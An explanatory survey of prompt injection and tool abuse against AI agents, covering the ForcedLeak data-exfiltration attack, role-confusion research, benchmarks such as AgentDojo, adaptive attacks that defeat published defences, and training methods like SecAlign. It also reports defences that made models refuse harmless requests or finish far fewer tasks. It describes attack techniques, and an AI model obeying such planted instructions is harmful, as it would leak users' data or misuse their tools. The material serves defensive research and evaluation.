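# Defending deployed AI agents against prompt injection and tool abuse: adversarial training, runtime protection and joint work between companies

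## How prompt injection turns an agent's tools against its user

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. With a plain chatbot, the harm is mostly limited to a bad answer. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can call tools such as email, a browser or a terminal. Because the agent has its user's permissions while it reads text written by strangers, the same attack can make it leak private files, spend money or run code.

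Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, after Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was told to translate a sentence and instead obeyed a command inside it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack after SQL injection, in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs part of that input. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately. Willison wanted language models to separate instructions from data in the same way, but in April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architecture of the time.

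In those early examples, the attacker typed directly into the application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the user is innocent and the hostile text is in something the model fetches. They put instructions invisible to human readers on a web page, which changed the behaviour of Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, when it read the page from the browser's sidebar. They also expected attacks on personal assistants that read email, look up private data and send messages.

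Prompt injections are still classed as direct or indirect. An attacker types a direct injection into the conversation, or places an indirect one in content the agent reads, such as a web page, file or tool output. Indirect injection matters more for agents because the victim does nothing unusual. It often leads to tool abuse, in which the attacker gets an agent to use one of its permitted tools for a purpose its user did not authorise. For example, an attacker can misuse an agent's access to email without stealing a password or finding a bug in the email program.

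### The agent loop and four places to interrupt it

A language model takes a text and continues it. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns it into an agent. The harness assembles a text from the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request to run the tool with stated inputs. The harness runs the tool and appends the output to the same text. The model then reads the whole text and writes the next step, which may be another call or the final answer.

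Markers in the text label each part as system, user, assistant or tool. These roles are ranked, so the agent should treat a tool's output as information and never as a command. But the markers and the text they label share one channel, which *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes as a single continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments a model works with.

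In an invented case, a bookkeeper asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. The assistant can read the mailbox, search it and send messages. It calls the reading tool, and the harness adds twelve messages to the stream. One of them, supposedly from a supplier, contains a paragraph telling the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. If the injection works, the assistant searches for the invoices before it writes the summary. The search results also enter the stream, and the assistant then calls the sending tool with the outside address. Finally it writes the summary the bookkeeper wanted, and she may notice nothing. Every call was well formed and used a tool she had allowed.

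A defence could have acted at four points:

1. **The model's training.** Before the email ever arrived, the developer could have trained the model to treat tool output as information and carry on summarising. Many developers teach an explicit ranking of sources, the instruction hierarchy.
2. **Screening of the incoming text.** A guard classifier, a separate model that labels text or actions as malicious or harmless while the agent runs, could have read the supplier's message first.
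3. **A check on the tool call.** Software outside the agent could have compared the call with the request before running it. A summary does not require sending anything to anyone.
4. **A limit on where data may go.** An external policy, meaning fixed rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model, could have barred invoices from leaving for an unknown address, whatever the model had concluded.

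These points differ in what they need to get right. Training and screening both depend on judging language, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says plainly that this has become hard. The most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories: a message about a restructuring, a list of routine chores, a claim that the assistant already has authorisation. A filter then has to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it. A check on the tool call has more information to use, because it has access to both the request and the proposed action. The data limit doesn't require any judgement about the email, but it is crude, and will also stop the bookkeeper from sending an invoice to a new customer.

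The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes a nearly identical email case. It makes the same distinction between the model, which fails in ways that are hard to predict, and the agent's surroundings, where conventional controls work and largely determine how far the damage spreads. The same injection does little damage when the agent has narrow permissions but a great deal when it can reach every file and stored password.

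### ForcedLeak

In July 2025, researchers at Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, carried out an attack of this kind on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for businesses to build agents that work with their customer records. They named the attack ForcedLeak, reported it to Salesforce on 28 July and published it on 25 September. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale.

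*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a copy of Noma's own write-up posted to a security forum, describes the attack step by step. Salesforce customers can put a form on their website where visitors leave their details, and each entry becomes a sales lead in the database. Most fields in the form took 40 to 80 characters, too few for the researchers' instructions, but the description field took 42,000. The researchers placed their instructions there, mixed with harmless questions. The instructions took effect only when someone playing an employee asked the agent, in ordinary office language, to look at the lead and answer its questions. The agent then looked up the email addresses of the leads in the database, wrote them into the web address of an image, and put that image in its reply. Software that displays such a reply requests the image, and the request sends the email addresses to whoever runs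 the server.

Salesforce's content security policy, a list of the domains from which a page may load images, should have blocked the request. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for five dollars, so the policy let the request through. The model had failed before the policy did, and Noma also faulted the form for letting unsanitised text through.

Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses on its agents' output. In its alert, quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce describes this as a control on data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". The control does not show whether the model would still follow planted instructions. In August, Salesforce had also made Agentforce ask a person to confirm certain actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, according to its *Security Advisories*. Those notices do not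 mention ForcedLeak, and the confirmations would not have stopped it because displaying an image is not one of the listed actions.

Noma demonstrated the attack on a system it had set up, and SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* likewise describes what an attacker could have done, not a theft from customers. Itay Ravia, who heads the research group Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, a flaw his group had earlier disclosed in a Microsoft product, and that many other agent platforms were vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

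### Why a model takes data for instructions

Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this helps less against injection than one might expect, because forwarding invoices is an ordinary request that the bookkeeper might make herself. Injection differs from jailbreaking in this respect. In Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, a jailbreak tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model, while an injection attacks an application that combines trusted instructions with untrusted text. The jailbreaker is usually the user, asking for something forbidden, but in an indirect injection the user is the victim.

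People disagree about whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection. NIST, the US standards institute, classified jailbreaking as direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only if it imitates a more privileged role.

Imitation is central to their explanation of why the model would act on the supplier's email even when the stream labels it as tool output. They attribute this to role confusion, meaning that inside the model, what a piece of text sounds like outweighs the label around it.

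To test this, the researchers wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to guess the marker from the model's internal activations and so show which role the model assigns to each word. Because the words were the same under every marker, the probe could learn only from the marker's effect on the activations. Next, they took users' messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output, the same label that a command hidden in an email would carry. If the models assigned roles by label, the probe should have placed almost all of this text in the tool role. Across four models, it gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88% and the tool role less than 20%.

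Attacks also succeeded more often when the command scored higher on the probe's measure of how much it resembled user text. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 framings for one fixed command to send out a file, hid them in web pages and had an agent summarise the pages. Some framings simply announced that the next lines came from the user. These made up 24% of all framings but accounted for all of the top 5% by probe score. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% in the group with the highest.

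Many current models write working notes before they answer. In another experiment, the researchers added forged notes in the same style to a harmful request. An absurd reason for complying worked in 60% of cases and a plausible one in 63%, which suggests that the quality of the argument made little difference. When a second model reworded the forged notes to remove their characteristic style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

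This is good evidence that style and self-description account for much of an injection's success, but weaker evidence for the whole mechanism. The probes covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. The researchers changed the wording and measured both the probe's reading and the outcome, but did not alter the model's internal state directly, so the wording may partly affect the outcome in some other way. The reading did still predict success among framings that claimed the same role. In June 2026, Willison took the paper to confirm that models cannot keep privileged and untrusted text apart. That goes somewhat further than the paper, which lists clean separation as an open research question.

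If the account is broadly right, it affects how much protection training can give. A model may ignore the supplier's paragraph because it recognizes the email as data, and then the wording doesn't matter. Or it may ignore the paragraph because it resembles attacks seen in training, and then a new wording can succeed. Ye and colleagues think current resistance is mostly of the second kind. OpenAI's comparison with social engineering suggests a problem that would remain even if role confusion were cured, because a human clerk who knows that an email came from outside sometimes still pays the false invoice.

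### Counting attacks and finished work

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or scenarios in which the attacker reaches its goal. Measuring it requires a concrete test for success. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks per model and counted a success only when the agent uploaded the secret file to a remote server, not when it merely mentioned the instruction.

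An agent that refuses everything would score well on this number alone, but it would score zero on task completion, the share of runs in which the agent finishes the user's task. Safe task completion is a stricter measure, the share of runs in which the agent finishes the task and the attack fails. In an example with invented figures, suppose three agents each face the bookkeeper's inbox 100 times, with a planted email every time.

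| Agent | Attack succeeds | Task finished | Both happen | Safe task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| No defence | 40 | 95 | 38 | 57% |
| Defended | 5 | 85 | 4 | 81% |

The agent that refuses everything has the lowest attack success rate, and the undefended agent has the highest task completion rate, although it also leaked the invoices in 38 of its 95 finished runs. The third measure, safe task completion, cannot be calculated exactly from the other two. The undefended agent finished 95 tasks and was successfully attacked 40 times. Those totals alone are consistent with safe task completion anywhere from 55% to 60%, so a tester has to record both outcomes for each run.

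The success rate of an attack can be much higher per scenario than per attempt. Willison (2026) quotes an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, covering 72 indirect injection scenarios and 720 attempts, or ten per scenario on average. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so both rates were zero. If 36 attempts had succeeded, each in a different scenario, the rate per attempt would have been 5%, but an attacker free to try ten times would have succeeded in half of the scenarios.

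Anthropic's zero was also measured only on those scenarios, and it doesn't show how much of the users' work the agents finished. Willison has since reported an attack on the same auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who puts its success rate at 80%. Success rates against the same agent can differ greatly between a fixed attack, written in advance, and an adaptive one, revised in response to the defence.

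## How defences are tested, and why fixed tests mislead

To test a defence, a researcher needs tasks for the agent, injections to plant in the data it reads, and a way to check what it did. The most popular source of all three is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates four workplaces: an office suite with email, calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. Each contains invented data, tools that read or change the data, and places where an attacker could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.

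The benchmark's first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending a stranger a security code. Each user task is paired with every attacker goal in the same workplace, which gives 629 test cases. The office workplace, for example, has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which make 240 of those cases. By June 2026 the benchmark had more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

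Ordinary code checks the outcome by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. Besides the attack success rate, they report how many tasks the agent finishes when nobody attacks and how often it finishes the task under attack with no harmful side effect. This last measure is close to safe task completion.

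AgentDojo's designers warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, so they made it possible for others to add new ones. Several developers nevertheless tested their defences against the attacks that came with AgentDojo and reported attack success rates near zero.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed early on how such a figure can mislead. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tried them on the rest. The success rate rose to 81%, and the new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces.

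### Attacks revised against the defence

CAISI's new attacks were adaptive. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works or can query the defended agent, and revises the attack text after seeing the result of each attempt. Computer security researchers have long held defences to this standard, on the principle that a defence should work even against someone who knows its design.

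In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied it to 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of their attacks repeatedly generates candidate texts, scores the results and uses the promising candidates to generate better ones. They ran this search in four ways.

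The first method, gradient search, uses a model's internals to calculate which changes of wording would help an attack succeed. The team found it unreliable and used it on only one defence. In the second, reinforcement learning, an attacking model had five tries per session, received the response and a score after each, and had its weights adjusted over many sessions. In the third, an evolutionary search, one model rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, while another graded from 1 to 10 how close each had come to succeeding. This search was limited to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth method was to pay people to write attacks.

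Three of the 12 defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text with special delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, adds wording chosen by an optimiser. Attacks on RPO succeeded 98% of the time. Another three defences retrain the model. Attacks succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which is also aimed at jailbreaks, and in 96% of cases against Meta SecAlign. Four more are guard classifiers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, attacks got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor in at least 90% of scenarios, and past PIGuard in 71%.

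The last two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on keeping something secret from the attacker. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, they must have come from the tool outputs, and MELON raises an alarm. When the attacker didn't know about the second run, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios on one model. When the attacker did know, the search soon found injections that behave differently when the task is a summary, and the rate rose to 95%. Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text can distract a model from repeating a secret word, and it failed in every case.

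The paper's best-known finding is that Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. The results for each model complicate this finding. Each cell below gives the success rate of a fixed attack, then of the evolutionary search, as a share of scenarios.

| Model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
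|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

The 1% comes from Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained by its developers to resist injections, which let through only 5% without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting hardly affected even the fixed attack. The figure of more than 95% doesn't hold for GPT-5 Mini, where the search failed in about half of the scenarios with Spotlighting and in about a third with Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not show it. For all four models, the fixed result was a poor guide to the adaptive one. The search also needed few queries, with a median of 14 for successful searches against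 Gemini with Spotlighting.

In the human study, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in 40 challenges built on AgentDojo. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, edit their text and submit again, and at least one person solved each challenge. Both the people and the automated search attacked 29 scenarios. The people collectively succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since many of them attacked each scenario independently while the search had a single run. Among individuals who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

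Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection could not have changed such a plan, so the attack was bound to fail. They point out that these designs also suit fewer tasks.

### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger competition, which the security company Gray Swan AI hosted on its platform. Gray Swan also built the benchmark and wrote the paper. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, Meta helped to develop the scenarios, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI commented on the scoring and the scenarios, and OpenAI gave feedback on the paper. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* confirms the partnership and adds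 that the agency will use the data to improve its measurements. The 13 models under attack came from nine companies, including Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which the paper does not name as collaborators.

Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts in 41 scenarios, in which agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through screenshots. In most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply, a stricter test than AgentDojo's. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

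No model resisted every attack. The attack success rate per attempt was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini and Kimi K2 have similar scores on a hard science exam, so general ability does not explain the gap between them. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how each developer trains its models. The same results look worse when counted by scenario, as participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

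The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model to see whether they transferred. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded at rates between 44% and 81% on the other models. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. But none of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5, so a developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones can expect a reassuring result even if the model is unsafe.

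The competition's attacks have since become a fixed test. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reports that by autumn 2026 fewer than 1% of these attacks worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers then ran a swarm of attacking agents that share notes and build on one another's best attempts. The swarm still found injections that worked on all the Gemini versions and open-weight models tested, and more capable attacking models found more of them.

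The attacker's goal in this experiment was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals because a model that accepts injected text as an instruction may still refuse to follow it if the action is harmful. This measures more cleanly whether models obey tool output, but it doesn't show how often the same models would do real damage.

### The same attack in a different place

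Most of these tests put the injection in a tool's output. Attackers who publish a tool or can alter it can also put the injection in its description, the text that tells the agent what the tool does. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo, placing the same injected text in either the output or the description. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% in the output and 6.8% in the description. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was safer depended on where the text was placed.

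For most models, however, testing only tool outputs did not miss a large weakness. It understated the worse of the two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points, and two models account for most of the large gaps. The text was also fixed, and adapting it to each place might change the results.

How well defences worked also depended on whether the attack came through tool outputs or tool descriptions. On a subset of banking tasks, repeating the user's request cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withholds tools the task does not seem to need stopped both attacks completely, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent finished when there was no attack from 64.6% to 27.1%.

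Agents that browse the web from screenshots can encounter prompt injections as visual elements of the page. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built pages with pop-ups that look like ordinary requests to sign in, pass a security check or allow notifications. The button leads to the attacker's site or file, but the address appears only in the page's code, so a defence that reads the screenshot cannot see it. An attacking model had up to ten rounds to rewrite the pop-up using feedback from the defence. The researchers counted an agent as compromised if it completed the attacker's action, such as typing into a fake login page, before the defence raised an alarm.

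The adapted pages compromised agents in 92% of runs on average, whether the agents saw only screenshots or also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. Adaptation accounts for little of that average, because the original pages already succeeded in about 90% of runs with no defence, and most of the defences barely lowered that figure. Several of the same defences had cut success to nearly zero on an older set of pop-ups that openly state their malicious purpose, so fixed tests can mislead even when the attacks aren't adapted.

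The effect of adaptation is clearest for the few defences that worked at first. SnapGuard, a detector that reads screenshots, held compromises to 16% on the original pages for agents given the list of page elements, but the adapted pages succeeded in 81% of runs. All the main experiments used one small model with 8 billion parameters as the agent, so the absolute rates may not carry over to the strongest agents. However, the adapted pages also worked on two other models.

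Zhang and colleagues also retrained one of the failed detectors on their attack pages. Compromises fell to zero, but the detector raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of pages with legitimate pop-ups, depending on the type of agent, up from about 1%. The zero is also a fixed-test result, because the test used the original attack pages rather than pages revised to evade the retrained detector.

### From one attempt to many

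A rate of 0.5% per attempt sounds small, but an attacker who can send one email can usually send 200. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.5% and *k* = 200, this gives about 63%.

The calculation is useful as a warning but often inaccurate as a forecast, because attempts are rarely independent and rarely have the same chance of success. Suppose 0.5% is an average over many scenarios, and attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of twenty and never in the others. After 200 attempts at each, the attacker has succeeded in about 5% of scenarios, rather than the 63% the formula gives. When the chance of success differs between scenarios, using the average in the formula always overstates the share in which the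 attacker succeeds. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by replacing the single *p* with a Beta distribution, which describes how the chance of success varies from case to case.

In practice, repeated attacks have succeeded less often than the formula predicts. When CAISI repeated its attacks on five AgentDojo goals 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt on every goal had a 57% chance of success, the formula would have predicted almost 100%. In the public competition, Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but participants succeeded in 13.

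An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections against web agents, reports the success rate of the original injections on 1,024 tasks and the share of tasks on which an attacker who could revise the text succeeded within 64 attempts. The middle column below applies the formula to the first of these figures.

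| Agent's model | Original injection, one attempt | Formula, 64 attempts | Revised injections, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 85% | 93% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 32% | 95% |

The formula gives a figure that is far too high for Sonnet 5 and far too low for Kimi K2. The fixed test also ranks the two models in the wrong order. Kimi K2 looks more than three times as safe as Sonnet 5 on the original injections, yet the adaptive attacker succeeded on three times as many tasks against Kimi K2 as against Sonnet 5. Much of the remaining risk for Sonnet 5 comes from attacks that only change the agent's answer. When the attacker's goal was to change something in an application, the attack success rate was 8% for Sonnet 5 and 91% for Kimi K2.

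The number of attempts needed for a successful attack also depends heavily on the attacker. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge to attack an email assistant, the teams that eventually got past a text classifier needed 89 submissions on average, with a standard deviation of 426. Those that got past a language model acting as judge needed 506 on average, with a standard deviation of 948. The judge clearly increased the number of submissions needed, but the results vary too much for either average to reliably predict how many the next attacker will need.

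### What a result has to state

Two success rates are comparable only if the attackers had similar access. Participants in the public competition saw the whole conversation before the injection and knew which action they had to cause, which few real attackers would. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks with a single chance to inject, rather than an estimate of how often attacks happen. Even passive access matters. In *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026), letting the attacker read an earlier, innocent conversation between user and agent raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 20% to 34% for one model.

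A report also has to state the number of attempts and the denominator for its success rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends reporting both per-attempt and cumulative rates, checking whether the attempts were near-copies, and stating how the test proceeds after an early success.

Tests of a defence should report task completion alongside the attack success rate. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard was the most resistant of the four guard classifiers with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but when there was no attack, it cut the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent finished from 74% to 39%.

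Finally, the reader needs to know which safeguards were on during a test. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off any filters they run around their models, and Kurakin and colleagues disabled Gemini's external protections, so their results describe the models rather than the products people use. Trajectory Labs' zero for Claude Code does describe a product, but it comes from different scenarios, so comparing it with the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 can't show that the product's safeguards made the difference.

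## Training a model on attacks prepared in advance

A developer can make a model more resistant to injections by including some in its training, each paired with the answer the model should give. In the simplest version, the developer collects the attacks before training and does not change them during it. This method is stable and takes few resources, and it has brought attack success rates on fixed tests close to zero. However, models trained this way have more than once learned a rule that the developer did not intend.

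### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI published an early recipe in April 2024. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed ranking instructions by their source. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's message, the model's own earlier outputs and, last, tool outputs. A lower-ranked instruction is aligned if it serves the same goal as the higher ones, and the model should follow it. Otherwise it is misaligned, even if it is merely unrelated, and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

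The training examples cover both halves of this rule. For aligned instructions, a language model wrote compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. The researchers placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them.

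The team used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write web browsing injections that would confuse the original, undefended model. They never trained this attacker against the model that was learning to resist it.

The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data. On the main tests, the model was up to 63% more robust than a copy trained only on ordinary data, and it was up to 34% more robust against kinds of attack left out of training. Scores on standard language tests were comparable. However, the fine-tuned model more often refused harmless questions about its system message and harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks.

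Later training recipes added levels to the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI put a developer role between system and user, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and gives more weight to more serious violations. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues also treated every instruction in a web page or tool output as misaligned, although real tools often return instructions that the agent needs. This simplification proved harder to correct than the limited number of levels.

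### StruQ and SecAlign

A ranking only helps if the model can detect where each source begins and ends. StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and three co-authors published in 2024, reserves special tokens to mark the start of the instruction, the data and the response. The software that assembles the prompt has to remove those tokens from outside text. StruQ then fine-tunes the model on examples that contain injected instructions. Training minimises the loss −log P(y⁺ | x), where x is the prompt containing the injection and y⁺ is the answer to the real instruction, which makes that answer more likely.

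Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that this leaves too much open. An image classifier has few possible labels, so making one more likely makes the others less likely. A language model has so many possible answers that raising the probability of one barely affects the attacker's preferred answer. SecAlign therefore trains on both answers at once, with a loss called direct preference optimisation:

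L = −log σ( β · [ log P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

- x is the prompt, including the injection.
- y⁺ is the answer to the real instruction, and y⁻ is the answer to the injected one.
- P is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and P₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training.
- β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the frozen copy. SecAlign uses 0.1.
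- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

In one pair from the later Meta SecAlign work, the instruction is to give a recipe for a named dish. The data consists of the word "omelette" and an injected question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer y⁺ is the recipe, and the rejected answer y⁻ is the history of yoga.

Before training, P and P₀ are equal, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises the log-probability of the recipe by 2 and lowers that of the yoga answer by 28. The expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (2 + 28) = 3, and the loss falls to about 0.05. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the recipe had fallen by 5 and that of the yoga answer by 35, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.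 Training can therefore reduce the loss while making the right answer less likely.

Chen and colleagues built their pairs from Cleaned Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers. They appended an instruction from another, randomly chosen example to the data in each example. The appended instruction's existing answer served as y⁻, so nobody had to label anything. In 10% of cases they also inserted a fake answer before the injected instruction, to suggest that the real task was finished.

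Adversarial training in its classical form would search for the most damaging attack on the current model at every step:

min over θ of the average of [ max over attacks a of L(θ, a(x)) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and a(x) for a prompt altered by the attack. SecAlign replaces the inner maximum with an attack written beforehand because GCG, a leading search method that uses the model's gradients, took more than 30 minutes per example.

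The tests covered five open models and 208 prompts. An attack counted as successful if the reply began with a word the attacker had chosen. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the strongest optimised attack succeeded on 97% of prompts with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. StruQ lowered the model's score for general helpfulness by about 4.5%, while SecAlign did not lower it.

### The last instruction

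Those prompts involved no tools. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the same training method to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and ran the model as an agent on AgentDojo. The training reduced the share of tasks the model finished without any attack from 59.8% to 6.2%.

Much of the damage happened because SecAlign always put its injections at the end of the data. The model could therefore succeed in training by ignoring whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after a system message that also contains instructions. A model trained this way returned an empty reply when asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment.

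Meta SecAlign makes two changes. It puts 45% of the injections before the data and 45% after it, while the other 10% still use a fake answer. It also takes both answers in each pair from the undefended model itself instead of an old dataset. When training used the model's own answers, varying the injections' position raised task completion on AgentDojo from 15.5% to 84.5%. Compared with the model's own answers, those from GPT-5, a stronger model, lowered completion to 57.7% and raised the attack success rate from 1.9% to 7.7%. Chen and colleagues think that imitating a style other than its own diverts the model's training from security.

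Training cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks against the 70B Llama model from 14.7% to 1.9%. Across eight tests of ordinary ability, the model's scores fell by at most 2.7 percentage points. The share of tasks it completed rose above the original 59.8%, but this gain is specific to the Llama model, which had sometimes failed to call a tool or repeated calls in a loop before training. Three other models lost between one and about two points on AgentDojo.

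### IH-Challenge

OpenAI's next public step was a dataset for reinforcement learning. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the correct behaviour as a process of elimination. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and goes through the roles from system to developer, user and tool. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, then

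Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if this leaves any response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it does not.

The model thus follows a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Taken literally, this rule would not protect the bookkeeper in the earlier example, because forwarding her invoices does not conflict with summarising her email. A higher-ranked message would have to forbid the assistant from acting on commands found in email.

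Each task contains an easy high-priority instruction, such as answering in valid JSON or never revealing a PIN. It also has an empty slot for a lower-priority message and a short Python program that grades the response. Because the tasks are easy, a failure usually results from the conflict between instructions. A program does the grading because the model in training might learn to fool a language model judge.

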